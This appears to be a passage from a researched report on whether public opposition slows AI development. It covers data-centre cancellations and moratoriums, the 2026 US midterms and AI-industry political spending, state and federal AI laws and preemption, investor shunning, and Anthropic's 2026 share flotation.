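| Heatmap Pro | Cancellations | January to September 2026 | Over 20 in the first quarter | At least $260 billion |
| Relae | Cancellations | July to September 2026 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Cancellations and delays | 2025 | 48 | $156 billion |
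| Data Center Watch | Cancellations and delays | January to March 2026 | 75 | $130 billion |
| Data Center Watch | Cancellations and delays | April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some projects more than once. Even for the same three months, Heatmap Pro's estimate of $130 billion is twice Relae's. Heatmap Pro thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. But Heatmap Pro and Data Center Watch both sell detailed versions of their data, so they have some interest in making local opposition look like a serious risk.

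All three trackers show more disruption than in 2025, but the increase has not been steady. Data Center Watch's count fell 40% between the first and second quarters of 2026. A few very large projects can also greatly change the dollar totals.

### Moratoriums

Some places now refuse data centres before anyone has proposed one there, usually with a *moratorium*, a temporary legal ban. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) gives several examples. Harpersville, Alabama, passed a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighbouring towns. Independence County, Arkansas, passed one that lasts through 2031, citing its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, acted after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.

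Bans like these don't appear in the cancellation counts, because there is no project to cancel. They may still matter more than some cancellations, because a developer that loses a site will often look nearby first, and communities there may have followed the dispute and passed bans of their own.

State governments have been slower to act. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium in April 2026, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a data centre in a town that had struggled since its mill closed. In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, ordered the first statewide moratorium. Her order puts a one-year hold on state environmental permits for data centres that use more than 50 megawatts, with exceptions for hospitals, research centres and education, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026).

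New York's order probably deprives the AI industry of very little computing power, and a ban is easier for a governor to impose where hardly anyone is building. The state had 148 data centres in February but only six more in planning, according to the Pew figures in Reason's *New York Becomes the First State To Ban New Data Centers* (2026). AP's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) adds that the largest developers had not been choosing the state anyway.

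### The Texas pause

Texas is a better test because developers do want to build there. *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them* (Cobler, 2026) reported that on August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre that developers wanted to connect to the state's grid. Approvals of new grid connections were to wait until the audit was complete. On September 21, he also told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits for these projects.

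The pause on environmental permits was incomplete and ended early. In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The regulator then suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). It resumed normal reviews on November 16, eight weeks after Abbott's letter and more than three weeks before the grid operator, ERCOT, was due to report its findings. The first permit after that appears to have gone to a $24 billion SpaceX project, according to Kern's *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (2026).

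Developers kept building the sites that already had approval. Oracle said in September that six of the eight buildings at its Abilene campus were finished, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, though Oracle has not confirmed this. Some developers are also avoiding the grid. Chevron, for example, is building a power plant for Microsoft that does not need a grid connection.

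An eight-week pause on permits would delay a two-year construction project by a few weeks at most. A longer pause may follow, since Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott in November, promised to keep approvals on hold until the legislature passes new rules. If she does so after taking office in January 2027, the effect on capacity could be much larger.

### How much computing power is that?

Heatmap News compares its $260 billion of cancellations with the more than $800 billion that the largest technology companies expect to spend on data centres and AI in 2026. The $260 billion is the full cost of projects that would have taken several years to build, while the $800 billion is one year's spending, so the comparison does not show that opposition has stopped about a third of the investment.

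Electricity gives a fairer comparison. According to Dagens PS's *Motståndet mot datacenter växer*, Goldman Sachs expects American data centres to need 66 gigawatts in 2027, up from 31 in 2025. If all 4.7 gigawatts of the projects cancelled in 2025 would have been running by 2027, and nobody replaced any of them, total capacity would have been about 7% higher without the cancellations. By the delay formula from the previous section, that loss equals a delay of just over two months at Goldman's growth rate.

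Two months is close to the longest delay the 2025 cancellations could have caused, because some of those projects would have opened after 2027 or never, and developers have probably replaced others. The maximum for 2026 should be higher, because the projects cancelled in its first nine months were worth more than twice those cancelled in all of 2025. There is no published figure in gigawatts for those nine months, so a similar calculation would be mostly guesswork.

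Many proposals were never likely to become data centres. Large customers waiting to connect to the Texas grid have requested 474 gigawatts from its operator, ERCOT, more than five times the highest demand the grid has ever met. Thomas Gleeson, chairman of the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here". A Texas law now requires applicants to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, which suggests that some developers apply in several places and expect to build in one. If a county refuses one of four applications for the same data centre, the trackers can record a cancellation even though no computing power is lost.

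### Would these projects have failed anyway?

Even a serious project can fail for reasons unrelated to residents' opposition. Developers need transformers, generating capacity and loans, and a shortage of any of these can stop construction. The National Law Review's *Data Center Development Faces a New Reality as Public Scrutiny Grows* lists scarce power and tighter credit alongside public scrutiny as limits on new projects.

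Delays are more common than cancellations. Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of the capacity planned for next year to open on time, and about 50% for the year after. Those figures include delays from all causes. The 25 projects cancelled after opposition in 2025 were about 3% of the 770 that Heatmap Pro knew to be in planning. This suggests that opposition was a minor cause of the industry's delays that year, although it also slows projects that survive. Of more than 90 projects planned in Pennsylvania, over a quarter have stopped or fallen behind after local opposition.

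Relae's data helps show how often opposition was the deciding factor. Of the 16 projects in its count for the third quarter of 2026, local governments formally denied seven and ended four more with zoning bans. It is fairly clear that local governments stopped those 11, even if some might have run out of money later.

The developers withdrew the other five, and their reasons are harder to judge. A company that can't find enough electricity may prefer to say it listened to the community, and a company that expects to lose a vote may blame the market.

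Banks now look more closely at local support before they lend, so a protest can stop a project before it reaches a planning board. A tracker might then miss the project or record it as a financial failure.

The projects that fail probably also differ from those that survive. A developer with secure power, plenty of cash and a large customer can fight for longer or make the town a better offer. Opposition should therefore hurt the leading AI companies less than speculative developers who hope to find a tenant later.

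### Do developers build somewhere else?

The headline totals don't subtract projects that reappear at another site. No published count of these projects seems to exist, which is the largest gap in the evidence. If developers quickly moved nearly all of the $260 billion in cancelled projects to other sites, the cancellations would mean some wasted planning costs and a delay of several months, but if they moved almost none, the result would be a real loss of computing power.

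Spending is an indirect measure of the effect of opposition. After three quarters of rising cancellations, the largest technology companies still expected to spend more than $800 billion in 2026, so they have evidently found other uses for the money. Some of it will pay for chips in existing buildings, and some for sites in places with less opposition. But this spending also reflects decisions made before opposition surged, and there could be a shortage of good sites for 2028 even though spending is high now.

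Relocation should get harder as opposition spreads. Data Center Watch found active opposition groups in 49 states in early 2026, and statewide moratorium bills in 14. A developer can still find a willing county, but that county may have a weaker grid or ask for more money. *The great data centre slowdown has begun*, an opinion article in The Straits Times, predicts that construction will continue but become slower and more expensive. That seems more likely than a halt or no effect.

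Developers that move abroad can still face opposition. The same article describes resistance in Chile, India, the suburbs of Tokyo and the Malaysian state of Johor. HeadTopics' *Data Centre Projects Face Cancellations and Community Pushback Across Australia* reports that the developer Quantum DC paused a 1,200-megawatt AI data centre in the Adelaide Hills after protests, and that another company abandoned an $800 million project in Sydney. The Australian industry also blames unclear rules, so protests may not be the only cause.

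Australia still has about 225 data centres in planning, more than the 165 already operating there. Some may serve demand that American sites would otherwise have met, but Australia was attracting investment for other reasons too, and there is no evidence yet linking a particular Australian project to one refused in the United States.

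## Do elections and laws turn public disapproval into limits on AI companies?

A planning board can refuse a building, but only a state legislature, Congress or a foreign government can make rules about how an AI company trains or releases its models. In November 2026 American voters elected many politicians who had promised to restrain the industry. But the main American laws on advanced AI so far mostly require companies to disclose more about their work, and the new Congress will find it hard to pass anything stronger.

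### How closely do governments follow public opinion?

Political scientists usually study whether public opinion changes policy by comparing polls with what governments did afterwards. In 1983, Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro made this comparison for 357 changes in American opinion between 1935 and 1979. When policy also changed, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time. Policy followed opinion most closely when the change in opinion was large and lasting and the issue was prominent.

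Martin Gilens and Page reached a less encouraging conclusion in 2014, after comparing the fate of 1,779 proposed policies with the preferences of middle-income Americans, affluent Americans and organised interest groups. Middle-income Americans often got what they wanted, but mostly when the affluent wanted it too. After allowing for the other two groups, they found that the average citizen had almost no influence. They also found a strong bias towards leaving things as they were. Even proposals with about 80% support became policy less than half the time.

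Critics think this understates the public's influence. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical model could give the same result even if average citizens had substantial influence. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about 90% of the proposals. When they disagreed, the affluent won only 53% of the time.

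That reply helps opponents of AI less than it seems to. It concerns rich and middle-income voters, whereas AI companies get much of their influence from lobbying and donations. The bias towards leaving policy unchanged also protects an industry that already has few rules.

How much of this protection lasts may depend on how much voters care about AI. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, draws on an older idea called "board room politics," in which officials and companies settle complicated issues among themselves when few voters care about them. If more voters start to care, politicians have more to lose by ignoring them.

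Some campaigners expect politicians to follow public opinion on AI eventually. The Center for AI Policy's *When Polling Is Ahead of Politicians* (2024) compares AI safety with marijuana legalisation, term limits and universal health insurance, which all had majority support years before politicians acted. But Congress still has no term limits and the United States has no universal health insurance, so the comparison also gives reason to doubt that public support for AI safety will lead to laws.

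### Does Congress listen to the public on AI?

Schiff tested whether the public influences what members of Congress say about AI. He collected about 4.9 million Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019 and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress. He sorted them by whether they mentioned innovation, ethics or international competition, and checked whether Congress posted more in weeks when the public did.

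A rise of one standard deviation in the public's posts, a fairly large increase, was associated with 22.4% more posts from Congress in the same week. The same rise in Congress's posts was associated with only 2.4% more from the public, so the influence seemed to run mainly from the public to Congress. For posts about innovation alone, the increase in Congress was 20.2%. For ethics it was 13.1%, too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.149), and for competition it was close to zero.

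Schiff concludes that the public influences Congress only when people talk about AI in general or its economic side. "Only" is a little too strong, because Congress averaged fewer than two posts a week on AI ethics, so the study could easily have missed an effect there.

The main result is also small, because a 22.4% increase amounts to one and a half extra posts a week from the whole of Congress. People who use the hashtag are probably not typical voters, and an outside event could have prompted both them and members of Congress to post. Schiff warns against treating the result as proof of cause. It is modest evidence that public attention can get AI onto Congress's agenda, but members who post about AI may not vote to regulate it. The study period also ends three years before ChatGPT's release.

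### What did AI money buy in the midterms?

The November 2026 midterm elections were a much bigger test. Two networks of super PACs, which can spend without limit but can't give money to candidates, fought over AI regulation.

Leading the Future wants light federal rules in place of state laws. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The Public First network wants stricter oversight and opposes overriding state laws. Scripps News reports that Public First Action, part of the network, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. According to HR NEWS (2026), Anthropic gave the money on condition that the network not spend it on elections. The fight was therefore within the AI industry as well as between the industry and its critics.

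| Network | Spending on the midterms | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Over $63 million | 10 of 17 |
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled |

Leading the Future had a success rate of 85%, compared with 59% for Public First, according to NDTV Profit. But many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Public First wasn't responsible for all its wins either, since it was a very good year for Democrats.

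Neither network seems to have trusted its money to sway general-election voters. The two spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to HR NEWS's summary of an analysis of federal records by The Intercept, a news site. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, even though Leading the Future had $34 million in hand.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote one of the first state laws on AI safety. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him in a Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat in June. He lost by about four points, 35% to 39.1%, with 85% of the vote counted. Public First spent more to support him, between $13 million and $15 million depending on the count, so industry spending alone doesn't explain his defeat. The winner, Micah Lasher, also had the support of the governor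 and the retiring congressman, and $10 million from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

The win may even have hurt Leading the Future. Bores said its spending drew attention to AI as an issue, and Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees protested.

The network spent over $4 million defending the Republican senator Darline Graham in South Carolina, which Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024, but she lost. Some of the candidates it helped to win don't share its views. It spent over $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, who then publicly supported state AI regulation. Money can still buy access to lawmakers, and a company needs fewer allies to stop a bill than to pass one.

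### Did AI decide the election?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterms. In the NBC exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) reports that 56% of voters called AI data centres a major factor in their vote for Congress, the figure that supporters of regulation quote most. That total appears to include people who called them crucial.

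KSL's *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*, citing the AP Voter Poll, reports that only about a quarter of voters said data centres were crucial, well below the shares for corruption and the cost of living. Nearly nine in ten voters named the cost of living as a factor in their vote, according to The Standard's *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, though that kind of question lets people name as many factors as they like. When NBC asked voters in October to name the single most important issue facing the country, just 3% chose AI data centres.

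CNN's exit poll also asked voters for their top issue, but AI was evidently not among the choices, so the poll can't show how many would have picked it. The shares that Blaze Media's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) lists for the economy, democracy, immigration, health care, foreign policy and crime add up to 100%.

Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) objects that 3% is a lot for an issue that hardly anyone would have named in 2024. It adds that voters mainly fear data centres will raise electricity prices, so polls record some of the anger about them as worry about the cost of living. Both points are fair, but voters can be angry about electricity bills without wanting limits on AI.

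The Democrats' win also has many other explanations, and Republicans would probably have lost the House even if they had opposed every data centre in the country. The president's party nearly always loses seats in midterms, and Trump's approval stood at 38%. CBS News (2026) describes the vote as a referendum on him. Most voters said that his tariffs had hurt the economy and that military action against Iran was the wrong decision, and nearly two-thirds blamed him for high prices.

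AI could still have added to the swing. In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), researchers describe their August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed local data centres, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opponents were still more likely to support Democrats after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics, so the link isn't explained just by Democrats disliking data centres more to begin with. But people who had turned against Trump may also have turned against the data centres he kept praising, which would produce the same pattern.

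Comparisons between candidates give conflicting results. *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown* (Edwards, 2026) cites a Newsweek analysis in which the lawmakers most supportive of data centres were the most likely to lose their seats. If most of those lawmakers were Republicans, they would have done badly anyway. But Reason cites figures suggesting that Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising did worse than Democrats who didn't. The Democrats who ran those ads may have been in harder races, or their opponents may have taken the same position, so that the issue gave them no advantage.

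Local referendums are clearer evidence because voters decide the question without a party label attached. Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, tracked 47 of them in 12 states. In 44 of the 45 where counting was complete, voters approved restrictions, turning disapproval directly into law. These places aren't typical, since a town usually holds such a vote only after residents have organised against data centres, and 21 of the 47 votes were in Ohio.

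Disapproval may have had its largest effect before anyone voted. David Crowley, a Democrat running for governor of Wisconsin, opposed any moratorium on data centres but supported one after his Republican opponent took a tougher position and attacked him. Data Center Watch found that 32 of 34 winning candidates for governor supported stronger regulation or restrictions, and 12 of them supported bans or moratoriums. When both candidates move towards the public's position, the choice between them no longer depends on AI, and exit polls will not measure much of the public's influence. It is uncertain whether politicians who changed position that quickly will keep their promises in office.

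### Which AI laws could slow development?

A law slows AI development if it lets officials stop or delay a model, limits the compute that companies can use, or makes development much more expensive. Most laws that have passed do none of these.

| Law | Main requirements | Can officials block a model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | No, but they can seek fines |
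| New York's RAISE Act (2025, later amended) | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents | No, but they can seek fines |
| Illinois's law on AI therapy (2025) | Keep AI from providing therapy in place of a licensed professional | Only for that use |
| The European Union's AI Act (2024) | Assess and reduce serious risks of the most powerful models, report incidents, keep them secure | Yes, within the EU |

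California's law requires the largest developers to write a safety plan and report incidents. This takes some staff time, but the cost is negligible for a company that spends billions on a model. Fines of up to $1 million per violation are also small for such a company.

New York came closer to a real limit. In 2025 its legislature passed a bill that would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The public had no obvious way to notice, because a headline about a new AI safety law would be the same with or without the ban.

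The Illinois ban limits what companies can sell but not how fast they can develop AI. A chatbot company would lose some customers in one state but could still train its next model on schedule.

The European Union has the strongest formal power. The European Commission can restrict a powerful model, or order it withdrawn from the European market, if the developer fails to deal with serious risks. That could cost a company a lot of revenue. But an American company could still train the model in the United States and release it outside Europe, so the most likely effect is a later European launch.

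An outside audit that a company must pass before releasing a model could delay the release by weeks or months, while a yearly audit would probably delay nothing. Disclosure rules can also have an indirect effect, because a company's report of a dangerous incident gives journalists, investors and prosecutors something definite to act on. That could lead to a stricter law later, but only if the incident is bad enough to hold people's attention.

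The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) also reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor in May 2026 to veto a broad AI bill, but he signed it.

The industry and the White House have had more success in other states. Colorado passed a wide-ranging AI law in 2024. xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the law with a version based on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that the new version dropped many of the original's safety and testing requirements.

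In February, the White House called a Utah Republican's bill on AI transparency "unfixable," and it died in the state senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, challenged a sitting senator from his own party in June and won by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result suggests that defying the White House on AI did him little harm. It doesn't prove that Utah's Republicans wanted the bill, because many things can decide a state primary.

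The federal government has mostly sought promises from companies instead of passing laws. In September 2026, Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, so a company that broke it would risk embarrassment but no legal penalty.

### The fight over preemption

AI companies would rather have one weak national law than many state laws. They could get it through *preemption*, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Matt Schruers, who runs the tech trade group CCIA, argues that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies. If he is right, state laws may slow small developers more than the leading labs, which can afford the lawyers.

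Supporters of federal preemption of state AI laws have tried several times and failed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on such laws from a budget bill. That November, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were looking for another way to pass a ban.

Trump then acted without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and cut off some federal broadband money from states whose laws it considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither the president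 nor the commission has the power to do this, and notes that none of these measures is a statute. A state could lose money or spend years in court, but its law would stay in force unless a judge struck it down.

Congress has gradually moved closer to the states' position. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). That month, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against a three-year freeze. In July, the two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers only developers of very large models. It would stop states from adding to developers' duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but would leave states free to protect children.

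On November 19, two weeks after the election, Trahan proposed to turn this into "floor preemption", in which the federal law would override only state laws that protect people less than it does. This would be a large change for companies, because the federal law would set a minimum instead of a maximum. They would also still face much of the patchwork of state laws they wanted to get rid of.

The timing suggests that the election helped, though Trahan may have wanted a floor all along and only gained the votes for it in November. The bias towards inaction that Gilens and Page found has also hurt the industry here, because states can pass and keep AI laws unless Congress stops them.

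### What has happened since the election?

When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and a Senate majority of 56 to 44. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so a regulation bill would need at least four Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Overriding a veto from Trump would take 11 Republican senators and about 30 Republicans in the House.

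Some bills could still win those votes. The day after the election, Josh Hawley of Missouri became the most senior Republican to support a national moratorium on data centres. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that members of both parties have started a House caucus on AI safety, which has more than two dozen members. They also report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes, and that her new version would add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. Without a Republican partner, her bill may become a statement of what Democrats want rather than a law.

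Democrats disagree among themselves too. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. Hearings and subpoenas are more likely than laws, since a majority can order them without Republican votes or the president's signature. They could reveal safety incidents but couldn't force a company to stop a training run.

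The AI measure that moved fastest in November was a plan to restrict chip sales to China. An espionage scandal at the chipmaker Nvidia led both parties' House leaders to support adding restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips, which could slow Chinese developers considerably. The pressure came from a fear of falling behind China and had little to do with voters' worries. Schiff found no measurable public influence on how Congress talked about competition with China.

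States can act sooner than Congress. Democrats gained six governorships and full control of six more state governments, and Fiefia plans to bring his bill back to the Utah legislature in 2027, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Bills like his would mainly require disclosure. New limits on data centres are more likely to affect the pace of development, because they restrict compute directly and governors have promised them in states where developers want to build. Morgan Stanley says new state rules could divide the country into states open to new data centres and states without them. If that happens, the effect on AI companies will depend on how many more data centres the open states can accommodate.

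## Do investors, customers and staff pull back when the public disapproves?

Most AI laws so far cost companies little, but an AI company would be in serious trouble if investors stopped buying its shares, customers stopped paying or engineers stopped applying for jobs. These people can act without waiting for a majority. By late 2026 investors had become more wary of companies that build data centres, yet Anthropic, which depends on those companies, was raising record sums. Boycotts had moved some customers from one chatbot to another. Staff had changed a few company decisions, but there is little evidence that staff slowed development.

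### What does it cost a company if investors shun it?

If some investors refuse on principle to own shares in AI companies, the remaining investors must hold more of them. That leaves their savings more exposed to a single industry, and they will accept the extra risk only at a lower price. If a company's expected profits haven't changed, a lower share price gives buyers a higher expected return. The company must then sell a larger stake to raise the same amount, so its cost of capital rises.

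In *The Price of Sin* (2009), Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk studied whether investors avoid "sin stocks", which they defined as shares in American alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions owned about 23% of a typical sin stock, compared with 28% of similar companies. Pension funds and other institutions that answer to the public were especially likely to avoid them. Between 1965 and 2006, sin stocks returned roughly 3% a year more than comparable shares.

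Paying investors an extra 3% a year would be a heavy burden for an industry that needs as much money as AI does. But distaste may explain only part of that extra return. Hong and Kacperczyk point out that sin companies also face more lawsuits, and any investor would want compensation for that risk. David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi's *Sin Stocks Revisited* (2017) found that the extra return disappeared after adjusting for the companies' high profitability and cautious investment, which tend to accompany high returns in other industries too.

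Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen (2021) worked out how large the effect of abstaining should be on its own. Their model, in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, assumes that investors spread their money to get the best return for the risk they take. If the shunned shares are about as volatile as the market as a whole, a simplified version of their result is:

r = m × s × (1 − ρ²) × q / (1 − q)

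Here r is the rise in the return investors demand from the shunned companies, and m is the extra return they normally want for holding stocks instead of safe bonds. The shunned companies make up a fraction s of the stock market's value, and the investors who abstain hold a fraction q of all the money invested. The correlation ρ measures how closely the shunned stocks move with the rest of the market, and equals 1 when they move in step.

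For example, if m is 6%, s is 10%, ρ is 0.8 and q is 10%, the return that investors demand rises by 0.024 percentage points. A company that raised $10 billion would have to earn its investors about $2.4 million more a year, a negligible amount for an AI company. If half of all the money abstained, the rise would be 0.22 points, and about 82% would have to abstain for the rise to reach a full point. Berk and van Binsbergen also conclude that abstainers would need more than 80% of investors' wealth to have an effect that large.

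The effect is small because the investors who stay hardly have to change what they own. If investors with 10% of the money sell the shunned shares, the rest have to hold only about 11% more of them. Those shares also tend to rise and fall with the rest of the market, so holding a few more adds little risk.

A fear that laws or protests will reduce profits, by contrast, lowers what every investor will pay, including those who have nothing against AI. Disapproval should therefore affect funding mostly when investors expect it to cost them money.

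### What did Anthropic tell investors?

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a prospectus describing its finances and risks before selling shares to the public. The risks fill 93 of the 335 pages, compared with 38 pages for SpaceX, which went public in June, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's.

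Several of these risks come from public opinion. Most of the data centres Anthropic uses are in the United States, where it says opponents of data centres have become better organised and now coordinate across locations. It thinks its fame could draw their attention to projects linked to it. TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema* adds that the company is expanding its data centre network abroad to depend less on the United States.

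Anthropic also expects close scrutiny of its brand, as Raimonde reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of power, water and climate-related risks*. The company warns that some investors "may choose not to invest in us" if they find its environmental and social policies inadequate. Berk and van Binsbergen studied this kind of shunning, and their analysis suggests it should cost the company very little unless most investors do the same.

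Anthropic says a serious incident at any leading lab could set off a public backlash and strict rules for the whole industry. It also warns that customers, governments, employees or advocacy groups might object if it doesn't take a position on a sensitive issue, according to NDTV Profit.

A risk on such a list isn't necessarily likely, because companies include many of them so that shareholders can't later claim the company hid something. Jay Ritter, an IPO expert at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that long lists are common. But companies do choose what to include. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*, SpaceX doesn't seem to have listed opposition to AI itself, although AI was arguably its main source of future revenue.

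Before Anthropic's flotation, the PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes said in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that the company's biggest hurdles were computing power and energy. He didn't see regulation as much of a hurdle in itself. Regulation is harder to separate from these than he suggests, because a local ban on data centres limits computing power.

### Why did technology shares fall on November 5?

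Two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq Composite, an index made up largely of technology shares, fell 5.5%, its worst day in 19 months. Nvidia's shares fell more than 9%, and an index of chipmakers fell more than 12%. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026) attributes the fall to fears that the Democrats' victory would bring tougher regulation and slow the construction of data centres.

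The timing doesn't fit that explanation well. Investors already knew the broad result on November 4, when the wider S&P 500 index had its best day in three months. They also had other reasons to sell on the 5th. Qualcomm had just reported disappointing smartphone chip sales, and two Federal Reserve officials hinted at higher interest rates. Investors were already worried about how much the AI industry was spending, according to *Nasdaq 100 eyes $1.8tn loss as Democratic win sparks AI delay fears* (2026).

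Still, the order in which shares fell supports the political explanation. Shares of chipmakers and of companies that rent out AI computing power were already falling on November 4, while those of the largest cloud companies held up because investors hoped slower construction would curb their spending. Fear of higher interest rates would not obviously produce that difference.

The election therefore probably contributed to the fall, but nobody can say by how much. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the data centre capacity expected in the United States in 2028. Investors who took that estimate seriously had a reason to sell, regardless of their own opinion of AI.

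The day's losses took $3 trillion off the value of the companies in the S&P 500, but that money didn't come out of any company's construction budget, because a company gets money from its shares only when it sells new ones. A low share price hurts a company that is about to sell new shares, and Anthropic was two weeks away from doing so.

### Anthropic's flotation

Investors were lowering their estimates of Anthropic's value before the election. In early October they put its fair value as high as $2 trillion, according to The Paypers (2026). After a company briefing on its finances later that month, the estimate fell to between $1.4 trillion and $1.5 trillion. After November 5, discussions moved to $1.2 trillion or $1.3 trillion. The first drop was at least two and a half times as large as the second, so investors seem to have worried more about Anthropic's finances than about the election.

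They also had specific political reasons for concern. Anthropic has agreements for two data centres in Texas, one in Nueces County for $35 billion and one in Rockdale for $9.1 billion. It is also planning sites in Texas and New York under a $50 billion partnership, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Texas had just elected a governor who promised to delay approvals, and New York had a moratorium.

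Investors still bought Anthropic's shares when the company sold them on November 18 at $83 each, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, and the public sale raised $81.3 billion, the most of any flotation on record. Anthropic also planned to sell another $26 billion of shares privately to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports.

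Not all of that money is for building AI, because about $1.9 billion of it appears to come from shares that the seven founders sold for themselves. Anthropic itself sold 956 million shares, worth about $79.3 billion at the offer price. The private sale is also a poor test of investors' mood, because some of the buyers are Anthropic's suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud services and $31 billion on Microsoft's, so both have a reason to keep it well funded.

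The public sale is better evidence that hostile opinion has not stopped a leading lab from raising money. It doesn't prove that opinion had no effect, because the price might have been higher in a country that liked AI. The shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Anthropic would have raised about $13.5 billion more if it had sold them at that price. Its banks may have priced the shares cautiously because of the fall on November 5, but first-day jumps are common in public offerings.

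A lower valuation would have made little difference to Anthropic's budget. To raise $79.3 billion, a company worth $1.5 trillion has to sell shares equal to about 5.3% of its value. At $1.3 trillion, the figure is 6.1%. The owners would have given up less than one additional percentage point of the company, and Anthropic could have bought just as many chips.

Anthropic didn't urgently need the money either. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out that the company held more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it has committed to spending around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, and it can't cancel most of that. If sales disappoint, it may have to raise more money when investors are less enthusiastic.

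In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow development of its most advanced models. When trading opened, he promised to take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's own systems were safe. The buyers knew his views when they agreed to pay $83, so either they thought caution was compatible with large profits or they didn't expect him to slow down much. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as committing Anthropic to let in outside evaluators, but not to slow down alone.

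Berk and van Binsbergen think that investors who want to change a company should keep their shares and use their votes. That won't work well at Anthropic. The founders collectively control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so public shareholders who want faster or slower development can't outvote them.

### Who has found it harder to raise money?

Companies that build or power data centres have had more trouble with investors. SB Energy, part of the Japanese group SoftBank, delayed a flotation planned for September because its bankers couldn't find enough buyers at the price it wanted. The nuclear company Holtec postponed its flotation indefinitely and gave "uncertainty of data center development" as the main reason. The power company Aggreko slowed its plans too, although rising interest rates and a weak economic outlook also played a part, as Farrell reports in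 *Wall Street skeptical of data centre boom amid AI investment concerns*.

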